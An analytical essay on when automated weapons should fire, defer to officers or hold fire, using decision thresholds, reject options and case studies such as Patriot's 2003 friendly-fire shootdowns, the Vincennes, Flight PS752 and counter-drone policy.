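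Delay also moves the threshold. The probability needed to justify the treatment rose as its benefit fell, and the same happens when the ship fires late. Suppose losing the ship would be 25 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. An early interception saves the ship 80% of the time, but a late one saves it only 20% because debris still hits it. M therefore falls from 20W to 5W, and the threshold rises from about 5% to about 17%. A 9% chance that a contact is a missile would justify firing early but not late. A crew under pressure might well do the opposite and hold fire early, then shoot at the last moment.

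### Referring the unclear cases

A navy can let the machine act on contacts that are clear cases and refer the rest to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for pattern-recognition systems with this "reject option".

In the simplest version, known as Chow's rule, every error counts as a loss of 1 and every referral to a person as a smaller loss, c. The machine acts when the probability is above 1 − c, holds back when it is below c, and refers everything in between. With c = 0.2, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, the machine acts above 80%, and it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. The estimates can therefore be rough at the extremes, but not wrong everywhere, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the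 rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

Firing at something that isn't a missile and failing to fire at a real one rarely do equal harm, so the probability limits for firing and holding fire have to be worked out separately. Suppose the first mistake has a loss W of 10 and the second a loss M of 200, so M is still 20W. Suppose also that each referral to an officer has a loss of 1, which covers the delay and the officer's own mistakes. The expected loss from firing without asking is then below 1 only if the probability of a missile is above 90%, and the expected loss from holding fire without asking is below 1 only if that probability is below 0.5%. The software should refer everything between those limits to the officer.

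With only two options and a threshold of 5%, the ship fired at the flagged peacetime track, for an expected loss of 9.1. With referral as a third option, the software sends the track to the officer, for a loss of 1, and the officer reviews only about 1,100 tracks in every million. If the missile is so close that the expected loss from referral exceeds 9.1, the ship should fire. This is the delegation rule applied to a single contact.

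In the war, the software fires at flagged tracks by itself, but an unflagged track still has almost a 1% chance of being a missile. That is above the lower limit of 0.5%, so the software refers it to the officer. About half of all tracks would then be referred, and the officer would soon have a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for a referral depend on how busy the human experts are. If the queue raises the penalty from 1 to 2, the lower limit rises to 1% and the software stops referring unflagged tracks. Being short of staff then means accepting that a few missiles will get past both the sensor and the officer.

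Chow's rule refers a case to an officer when the machine's confidence is low, but the officer may be no better at it. Current research on "learning to defer" tries to fix this by training software to predict whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) states that when all errors are equally serious, the software should refer a case if the person's chance of being right exceeds the machine's. If the software has a 60% chance of being right about a blurred track and officers get such tracks right 55% of the time, referring it makes an error more likely. If the software has a 90% chance and officers are right 98% of the time, it should still refer the track. Online platforms already divide content moderation in a similar way. Models usually detect obviously prohibited posts, and people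 decide the ambiguous ones, where cultural context and common sense matter.

Nalisnick and colleagues also prove that the software that routes cases can't fully determine where the person or the machine is better when the person relies on information the software never receives. Its data would provide no special reason to refer the returning friendly jet whose automatic reply has failed, because only the captain has heard the radio message. The captain therefore also needs a way to take over a contact that the software has not referred, and enough time to do so.

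Giving a case entirely to one party can also waste information that only the other has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a medical example in which the correct answer depends on both the patient's vital signs, which the machine can use, and the patient's history, which the doctor knows. Even a perfect system for choosing between machine and doctor will make errors that they could avoid by pooling their information. On the ship, the obvious solution is to show the officer the software's estimate along with the contact. But Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof that no fixed, non-trivial rule for merging two well-calibrated forecasts can ensure that the result is never worse than the poorer forecast.

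### Setting the values in advance

All of these calculations need W and M, which somebody has to supply. In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, the US Air Force officers DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) propose a way to do this. They divide a choice into four steps: listing the alternatives, listing the possible results of each, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each result is worth. Machines would do the first three, with occasional human help. Only commanders would do the fourth, and they could do it beforehand so that the system could act at full speed in battle.

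A commander's stated trade-off between risk and reward is a more precise version of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call prespecified judgement. DeWees and colleagues argue that it would reflect a leader's values better than even carefully written rules of engagement. An order such as "avoid unnecessary risk" leaves each subordinate to guess how much risk is necessary. A stated trade-off can also cover combinations that the commander never considered individually.

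In one example, a commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier without losses and sinking two carriers at the loss of two fighters, since both score 1,000. If she strongly prefers one outcome, the points are wrong and she should change them.

The example also shows how easy it is to get the points wrong. Sinking one carrier and losing two fighters scores zero, the same as not attacking at all. Losing three fighters would bring the score to −500, and the software would reject the attack. Few admirals would refuse to trade three fighters for an enemy carrier, which may carry thousands of people and dozens of aircraft. The figures are only illustrative, but they look reasonable until someone works out what they imply. DeWees and colleagues suggest that developers show commanders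 realistic hypothetical choices to help them refine their values, and a question about three fighters would have exposed this problem.

#### Whether numbers can express the values

Commanders arguably already put numbers on M and W without saying so. An officer who fires at a contact with a 9% chance of being a missile is treating M as at least ten times W, even if he has never thought about it. Writing the ratio down at least allows someone else to object to it.

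Medical researchers have obtained such numbers for life and death. Horvitz and Rutledge asked a decision-maker to imagine an acute illness and a treatment that would either cure him instantly or kill him painlessly. They asked what chance of death would make this gamble exactly as good as receiving the ordinary treatment after a given delay. Repeating the question for longer delays showed how much risk he would accept to avoid each extra second, measured in "micromorts", or one-in-a-million chances of death. The values in their program came from an emergency physician, who was one of the two researchers. The method shows that a person can produce usable numbers, but it is weaker evidence that those numbers are right for others, and a commander is usually risking the lives of people who were not asked.

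The values assigned to outcomes can also be inconsistent. Elkan describes a well-known set of German loan records that came with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. The two entries for refusals should be equal, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was. The table counts a missed profit as a cost without counting an earned profit as a gain. A military staff could make a similar mistake by giving 1,000 points for sinking a carrier and −1,000 for letting it escape. That counts the carrier twice, so the software would sacrifice up to twice as many fighters to sink it.

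Fixed points also make every loss count the same, even though losing two fighters out of 200 is a setback and losing the last two may leave the fleet without air cover. A more complicated scale can account for this, but each refinement gives a busy commander more to understand and check. Civilian deaths are a separate problem because the law of proportionality limits them whatever points a commander assigns.

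Critics of using numbers to guide war often cite Vietnam, where the US defence secretary Robert McNamara used counts of enemy dead to measure progress. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* calls this a blunder and a warning against reducing war to mathematical estimates. The comparison with Vietnam is only partly fair to DeWees and colleagues, who want commanders to state what they value, not whatever is easiest to count. But software can give points only for results it can detect. It can probably detect that a carrier has sunk, but not how the sinking affects the enemy's willingness to negotiate, which may be what the commander cares about most.

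Agreeing on the numbers may be hard as well. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue in their Brookings report that automating parts of a decision can make it harder for an organisation to decide. An admiral, a lawyer and an allied government can all accept an instruction to take "reasonable care" around civilian aircraft because each can read it differently, but they would probably not all accept the same figure for W. Having that argument in peacetime would be better than discovering the disagreement after an airliner has been shot down, but they may not settle it before the system is needed.

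#### Whether the values still fit later

Values set in advance work well when the situations they cover are alike in the ways that matter. Inagaki describes airliners that delay the engine-fire bell during take-off until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet. The designers decided that for those few seconds a distracted pilot is more dangerous than a late warning. That trade-off is much the same on every take-off, so pilots don't need to reconsider it.

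Where situations differ, designers can set the values with a formula instead of fixed numbers. Protos started with default values for a typical patient and adjusted how quickly delay became dangerous according to the patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. A ship's system could raise W near an air route, or lower it once the area is closed to civil aircraft. A formula can only account for facts that someone anticipated and that the system can measure. Horvitz and Rutledge called their version a modest first attempt, and said that working out what a person values is in general a problem of diagnosis under uncertainty.

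The carrier is a much harder case than the take-off. If a ceasefire begins at noon, sinking the carrier might be worth 1,000 points at eleven and be a disaster at one, even though it would look the same to every sensor. DeWees and colleagues want commanders to keep the ability to adjust the values, but they also count it as a major advantage that subordinates, and potentially autonomous machines, could act in a commander's absence. If the radio link fails at half past eleven, the commander can no longer lower the carrier's value, and the machine could still sink it after the ceasefire begins.

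One remedy would be to make the values expire. A commander could authorise the carrier's 1,000 points for an hour at a time, after which the system would need a person's approval for each attack. An hour's limit would be dangerous for the ship's missile defence, because the crew could lose automatic protection during an attack. But the trade-off between the ship's safety and a friendly pilot's is unlikely to change much in a day, so the captain could safely set a longer limit.

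## Air and missile defence, where automatic engagement is already used

For more than forty years, some warships have carried guns that can find, track and shoot at missiles without anyone ordering each shot. The U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) dates the first installation of one such gun, the Phalanx, to 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea.

Shooting down missiles comes closer than any other combat task to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for replacing judgement with an algorithm. Radar measures position and speed directly. Once a rocket's motor has burned out, gravity and air resistance determine nearly all of its remaining path, so a computer can predict it from physics without a long record of earlier attacks. Engineers can stage the same engagement repeatedly on a test range and see whether the interceptor hits. The defender has few options and often less than a minute to choose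 one, so waiting for an officer may do more harm than the officer's better judgement would prevent.

Physics only predicts where an object is going, however. The defender also has to know what it is, and a friendly jet descending towards its runway can follow much the same path as a missile. The mistaken shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2020 all involved misidentification.

### A ship's close-in gun

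Phalanx deals with missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode, an engagement goes roughly like this:

1. The radar searches the air around the ship and detects an object.
2. The computer evaluates whether the object is a threat, mainly from its speed and course.
3. The radar tracks the object while the computer works out where to aim.
4. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, and the computer corrects the aim by comparing the paths of the rounds and the target.
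5. The system assesses whether it has destroyed the target, stops firing and goes back to searching.

GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older Navy description, notes that separate systems carry out these functions on most ships. Combining them in one system saves time, which matters because the gun is effective only within a kilometre or two, and a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers 1.5 kilometres in about five seconds.

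The crew's main decision is therefore whether to switch the gun to automatic. They can still stop it afterwards, which formally puts them on the loop, but five seconds is barely enough time to notice a mistake. If the ship's own helicopter is returning, for example, the decision that matters is probably the captain's earlier one to leave the gun in automatic.

The same gun can have a person in the loop when it engages a slower target such as a speedboat, rather than on the loop as with a missile. The current version, Block 1B, has a camera for use against small boats, helicopters and drones. According to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, the gun's control stations let operators identify a target visually before engaging it.

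Automatic fire is easier to justify for Phalanx than for a long-range weapon. Few harmless aircraft fly fast and straight at a warship a kilometre away, so a high proportion of the objects that do are attacking it.

### Iron Dome and the rockets it ignores

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, defends towns and military sites against rockets and other short-range weapons. Its radar detects a launch and measures the first part of the flight, which the computer uses to estimate where the rocket will land. If the estimated impact point is in open ground, the system does not intercept the rocket. If the impact point is in a protected area, the computer calculates where an interceptor could meet the rocket. The interceptor receives updates in flight, finds the rocket with its own sensor and explodes close to it.

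Ignoring a rocket is also a decision, and it depends on a value trade-off people made in advance when they chose which areas to defend. An orchard might count as open ground even though people are picking fruit there. The estimated impact point also has a margin of error, so near the edge of a town the system needs a threshold for how likely a hit must be before it fires. If a rocket landing in the town would be 100 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, the battery should fire whenever the chance of a hit on the town exceeds about 1%. The threshold should rise when interceptors run short, because each one becomes more valuable.

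In the usual public description, a soldier in the control post approves the launch after the computer has selected the rocket and the interception point. It is unclear how much thought the soldier can give each launch when dozens of rockets arrive together. Commanders and engineers make the more consequential choices before the attack, by drawing the defended areas and setting the firing rules.

The Israeli military reported that Iron Dome intercepted about 85% of the rockets it engaged in November 2012 and about 90% in 2014. These rates exclude the rockets that the system ignored. Suppose militants fire 100 rockets, and the system ignores 70 and intercepts 27 of the other 30. Its interception rate is 90%, although it has shot down only 27% of the rockets fired. The 90% is the fairer measure if all 70 ignored rockets land harmlessly, but if one of them hits a house, the rate does not include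 that error.

Some critics also doubt the claimed interception rate. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued from videos of the 2012 fighting that the true rate was probably below 10%. He said an interceptor usually has to meet a rocket almost head-on to destroy its warhead, but many smoke trails showed interceptors approaching from the side or behind. Defenders of the system, including the Israeli missile engineer Uzi Rubin, replied that the videos were an unrepresentative sample and that casualties and damage on the ground had been low. Low casualties are weak evidence by themselves, because sirens and shelters also save lives. A record matching every engagement to what landed, where, and whether it exploded would be much better evidence.

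Still, the dispute is mostly about whether the interceptor works. It has little to do with how well the computer predicts impact points, the part of the decision that Iron Dome most clearly automates. A mistaken launch also usually wastes an interceptor without killing a pilot, because aircraft rarely fly like rockets.

The American Patriot system has had a similar dispute over what to count. The US Army claimed a perfect record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq because Patriot destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. In *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information objected that the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches. One of those missiles blew up on its own, so 9 out of 23 would be an unfair score. But the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why Patriot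 failed to target several missiles fired at US forces and Kuwait.

### Patriot's two friendly aircraft

Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft in that war, killing three people. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put the American units' total at 11 engagements, so these two made up 18%. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army asked him to explain what had gone wrong.

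Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the manufacturer has described this as "man-in-the-loop (human) override", although an operator who can only override is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

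Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traced Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Near-total automation made sense for Safeguard because a nuclear attack would justify very high risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and identification is much harder. The Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode, but it began doing so in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles gave crews too little time to control each engagement. It kept relying on the mode afterwards.

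#### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot sent a coded query to the aircraft's identification friend or foe system (IFF) and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched.

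The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its lack of a reply. Engineers had based the criteria on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a jet beginning its descent met them. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

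The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the aircrew never knew to follow the procedure for flying without it. The aircraft might also have answered on a simpler, unencrypted channel, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a fuller picture of the airspace.

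The crew had followed their rules of engagement. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time learning to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also found no negligence but attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF. The British explanation is more convincing. Transponder failures are ordinary in a war with tens of thousands of flights, so a safe procedure can't depend on every transponder working.

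#### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before firing. They left the Patriot computers in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the supposed target, it switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

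The officer made a decision without knowing that it was a decision to fire. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that military investigators had traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries (report reproduced in the AI Incident Database). An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews had followed their training.

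#### What the investigators recommended

Hawley blamed decisions the Army had made long before the war. Patriot had misclassified aircraft in earlier tests, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. After 1991, the Army also used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 warning about this kind of reliance on automation. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

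The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three weaknesses: an encrypted IFF system that had already performed badly in exercises, poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating designed for heavy missile attacks. It recommended more operator control. It also counted a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, so automation was not the only source of misidentification.

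More human control can also be a mistake. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force required that it specifically authorise every Patriot launch, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. He considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would have been a better response to the Tornado shooting. All nine missiles that Patriot intercepted were ballistic, so tightening the anti-radiation criteria could have saved the Tornado without letting any of those nine through. Hawley still favours near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm human operators. He wants crews to learn from difficult cases when to trust the system, rather than trust it everywhere. He wrote in *Controlling armed robots*,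 a letter to a military journal, that the Army was slowly backing away from fully automatic operation.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that all 290 people on board died. The ship's Aegis system, an advanced combined radar and weapons system, had the correct altitude for the airliner.

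The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the engagement from the data tapes of the USS Vincennes. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from an airfield that both airliners and military aircraft used. An operator picked up a military IFF code and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. He had probably left his equipment aimed at the airfield, where it may have received another aircraft's signal. The ship's main system showed only the airliner's civilian code throughout.

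As the aircraft came closer, a crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on these reports without checking the display in front of him. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily, to about 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile, though several of the crew remembered about 7,800 feet. A medical team that examined the crew suggested "scenario fulfilment": having decided that the aircraft was an attacking F-14, people may have misperceived information that did not fit.

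One officer on the Vincennes called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides was watching the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. But the captain of the Vincennes first learned of the possible air attack about four minutes before he fired, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

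The display made things worse because the large screens could not show altitude as it changed and drew the 20-mile-wide air route as a single line. The airliner was three or four miles from the centre, well inside the route, but the captain took its distance from the line as a sign that it was not an airliner.

The investigating admiral concluded that if the captain had relied only on Aegis, he might not have fired. This is the strongest evidence from any of these incidents for trusting the machine over the people, but it concerns only measurement. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever claimed it could. He also doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. Crowe put most of the blame on Iran, and readers may reasonably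 discount that view because his own navy had fired, but a witness on the Sides corroborated the altitude data.

### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. Canada's Prime Minister criticised Iran for putting its air defences on high alert near a civilian airport without closing the airspace.

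The unit used a Tor-M1, a short-range missile launcher with its own radar. Binnie (2020) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Iran initially found the launcher misaligned by 107 degrees. The airliner was flying north-west on a heading of 309 degrees, but the error made it appear to the operator to be flying north-east on a heading of 56 degrees, according to World of Aviation. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore looked like an aircraft approaching from the south-west.

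Unlike Aegis, this machine gave its operator wrong information, because someone had set it up wrongly. The Canadian Forensic Team, in its *Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, judged it likely that the operator failed to align the launcher or to notice the error in the six hours after it was deployed. The team thought his immediate commanders should have noticed too, since an error that large should have been obvious to anyone comparing his reports with the wider air picture.

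Iranian procedure still did not allow an operator who could not reach the coordination centre to fire. Canada's Forensic Team, citing Iranian reports, recounts that the operator tried to reach the centre, got no response and fired anyway, then launched a second missile after seeing that the first had not destroyed the aircraft. Much of this account comes from Iran, which had an interest in blaming a junior operator. The Forensic Team also held senior officials responsible for exposing civilian flights to the risk.

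### Whether more automation would have helped

Automatic firing would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had already classified it as a missile. It would not have saved PS752 either, because the misaligned launcher would have given an automatic system the same false direction of approach. The engagement that hit the F/A-18 was already nearly automatic.

Whether automatic engagement would have prevented the Vincennes shootdown depends on the rule the system followed. A system that gave enough weight to the aircraft's climb and civilian code might have held fire. But the ship's crew had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after take-off, and a system programmed to engage any assumed enemy that kept closing and ignored warnings would have shot it down.

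Automation that can only prevent a shot looks more promising in all four cases. Iran's launchers could have required an electronic release from the coordination centre. Patriot could have required a separate command to fire after the launchers became ready, and Aegis could have warned the captain when a spoken altitude contradicted the radar. A check that the battery had loaded all its IFF codes might have saved the Tornado. Such locks carry a risk, because a jammed link to headquarters could leave a unit defenceless. A commander might accept that risk near an airport but not during a missile attack on a city.

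These errors also happen with newer equipment. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and shot it down. Its carrier group had been under threat from Houthi missiles and drones, but officials said the incident was preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

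### Drones and the case from speed

Defences against drones automate many of the same steps. Software can detect a small object, track it and aim a gun or jammer at it, but an operator may still have to identify it and approve the engagement. The Navy has adapted Phalanx for use on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, according to NAVSEA, its ship-systems command. The Block 1B version can also engage drones.

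The argument for automatic fire is weaker against a single small drone than against a missile. If a sensor detects the drone at 3 kilometres and it flies at 30 metres a second, the defenders have 100 seconds, which is enough for an officer to look at a camera image. Swarms create a shortage of time even though each drone is slow. If forty drones arrive together and the officer needs ten seconds for each, the officer can decide on only ten before the rest arrive.

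An officer could confirm that a formation of drones is hostile and authorise the system to engage all of them, without approving each shot. This is much safer if the authorisation covers only a defined area and lasts only a few minutes, so that the system does not mistake a rescue helicopter arriving later for another drone.

Faster decisions also don't prevent a gun from running out of ammunition. Phalanx carries 1,550 rounds and fires 3,000 a minute at drones, so it empties its magazine in 31 seconds. If each drone takes two seconds of fire, the gun can shoot at about fifteen. Against a large swarm, the software has to choose which drones to ignore, as Iron Dome does with rockets. This is harder with drones because they can turn, so their current course doesn't determine where they will land.

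More unauthorised drones have recently flown over US military bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. These are peacetime flights over American territory, where many drones may belong to hobbyists. Destroying a harmless drone usually costs its owner some money, but falling debris, stray rounds or jamming could endanger bystanders.

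On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone systems to units faster. ExecutiveGov lists four sources of delay that it targets: permission to connect and operate equipment, access to radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. The main changes are:

- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and must explain in writing any refusal to let a unit use a system.
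- If an approving official does not act within 30 days, the unit must notify the defence secretary's office.
- Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials can give temporary or conditional approval when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable.

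According to the department's announcement, printed in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the memorandum does not change the rules on using these systems in operations. Those rules include the federal statute that governs when the military may act against drones threatening certain sites in the United States. The memorandum therefore shortens the months-long wait before a weapon reaches a base but gives its software no new authority to fire. A corrected version dated 5 November changed how legal reviews reach the department's lawyers and, Vincent reports, told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

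It is sensible to count the harm caused by delay, since a base without defences suffers damage from every drone that gets through. But refusals now need a written justification, which may push officials towards approval even when the evidence is weak. The rule on safety reviews will depend on what counts as a "material change". Moving a gun from a desert base to one beside a commercial airport changes the aircraft around it, even though the gun and its software stay the same. Such a move should count as a material change, because Patriot got into trouble after the Army extended an automatic mode from the edge of space to crowded airspace.

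## Why calculated probabilities fail in new situations and against an adapting enemy

If a counter-drone gun has fired 500 times at a desert base without hitting anything harmless, that record is a good guide to how the gun will perform at a similar base nearby. The record is a much less useful guide to how it will perform beside a commercial airport, because it includes hardly any airliners, police helicopters or hobbyists' drones.

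A frequency is useful for a decision only if the new case resembles the recorded ones in the ways that affect the outcome. The difficulty of choosing which recorded cases to compare it with is called the *reference-class problem*. If a navy calculates how often fast contacts turn out to be hostile, first from all its records and then only from those made during a ceasefire, it can get two different probabilities that are both correct. The records don't show which one the captain should use, so he needs to know why contacts turn out to be hostile. The ceasefire matters most if the enemy government has ordered its forces to stop attacking, but the airfield the contact came from matters most if a militia that ignores the government holds it.

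Predictions based on physics largely avoid this problem, because physical laws are the same everywhere. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to be especially sceptical of predictive software, but exempts predictions that rest on well-understood physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land. Even so, the weather is reliably predictable only about a week ahead, although it is physical and has been measured for a long time. The paper also cites research showing that few models of combat have ever been adequately validated unless they were based on physics. Staffs still give commanders combat models that have not been adequately validated.

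More data wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. After a million tosses of a fair coin, an observer would know the chance of heads very precisely but still couldn't predict the next toss. Likewise, a long record of an enemy commander's decisions might show quite accurately that he attacks half the time, but not whether he will attack next time.

### When the reported probability stops being true

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions reflected in a model's training data and those in which it is used. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Conditions can also change over time. In 2020, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail because the pandemic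 changed people's habits.

An invented example shows how a calculated probability can mislead a ship's crew when conditions change. Suppose 1% of the tracks near the ship are hostile, and its software flags 99% of hostile tracks and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, it flags 990 of the 1,000 hostile ones and 99 of the 99,000 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged track is hostile is therefore 990/1,089, or 91%, and the software reports that figure. Then a company starts delivering parcels with a new drone that looks a lot like a missile on radar, and the software begins to flag 5% of harmless tracks. It now flags 4,950 harmless tracks along with the same 990 hostile ones, so the true probability falls to 17%. The software still reports 91%, because that figure is based on records from before the drones arrived.

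The crew would notice that they were getting more than five times as many alarms. But they couldn't tell why from the number alone, because a real increase in attacks could produce the same number.

| Situation | Alarms per 100,000 tracks | Reported probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 1,089 | 91% | 91% |
| New civilian drone raises false alarms to 5% | 5,940 | 91% | 17% |
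| Hostile tracks rise from 1% to 5.9% | 5,940 | 91% | 98% |

A crew that assumes the third row applies when the second does will shoot down thousands of parcel drones. In the second row, the way harmless objects appear on radar has changed but the base rate hasn't, so Elkan's correction for a changed base rate doesn't help.

The crew can check whether the 91% figure is still right by looking at a few of the flagged objects through a camera or from a helicopter. Of 20 objects, about 18 will be hostile if it is, and about three if the true figure is 17%. Even this small sample would be enough to show which figure is right, but the crew can only collect it if they don't destroy every flagged track at long range.

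Operators can't rely on the software to detect that conditions have changed. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares a trained model to a curve drawn through a set of points. Where the points are close together, the curve is close to the true values. In a wide gap between points, it may be far off, but it still gives a value, and that value looks no different from an accurate one.

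Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that read a question in which a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", refuses to operate on his son. Asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, the model answered that the surgeon was his mother. That is the answer to a similar, well-known riddle that tests assumptions about women, which the model had presumably seen many times. A report about an enemy convoy could mislead a model in the same way if it closely resembled a hundred earlier reports but differed in one decisive detail.

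### What testing can prove

Testing a system without seeing a failure puts only an upper bound on its failure rate. If the system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If a navy flies 300 friendly aircraft past a sensor and the sensor misidentifies none of them, the navy can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The test is too small to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand.

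Showing that a terrible mistake is rare can take an impractical number of trials. Patriot batteries in 2003 may have had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. To show with 95% confidence that a battery errs less than once in a million opportunities, the army would need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial failed, it would need nearly five million in total.

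A simulator can run three million engagements, but they would hardly be independent. If programmers wrote 200 scenarios and the computer ran each 15,000 times with slightly different weather, a mistake in how they modelled friendly transponders would affect every run. The trials also establish a failure rate only for the simulated conditions, so the 3/n rule does not apply to a parcel drone that nobody put in the simulator, however large n is. A software update weakens the evidence too, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

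Buyers should also check what counts as one trial. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that was right about 95% of the time on individual images, but some items needed 30 images each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error when inspecting such an item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. An army that tests a system on single images and then uses it to search whole towns could likewise face a much higher chance of error per search than it measured per image.

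### A guarantee that depends on familiarity

*Conformal prediction* is a method that gives a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list will include the right one. The most common version works like this:

1. Engineers set aside some past tracks, say 99, whose identity they know and which the model did not learn from.
2. They score each track by how badly the model did on it, for example as one minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
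3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new track, the software lists every label whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.80, and the model gives a new track a 70% chance of being a missile, 25% of being a fighter and 5% of being an airliner. These labels score 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, so the list contains "missile" and "fighter". The true label will be on the list at least 90% of the time, because the score of the new track's true label is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among the other tracks' scores, and 90 of those places are within the cut-off.

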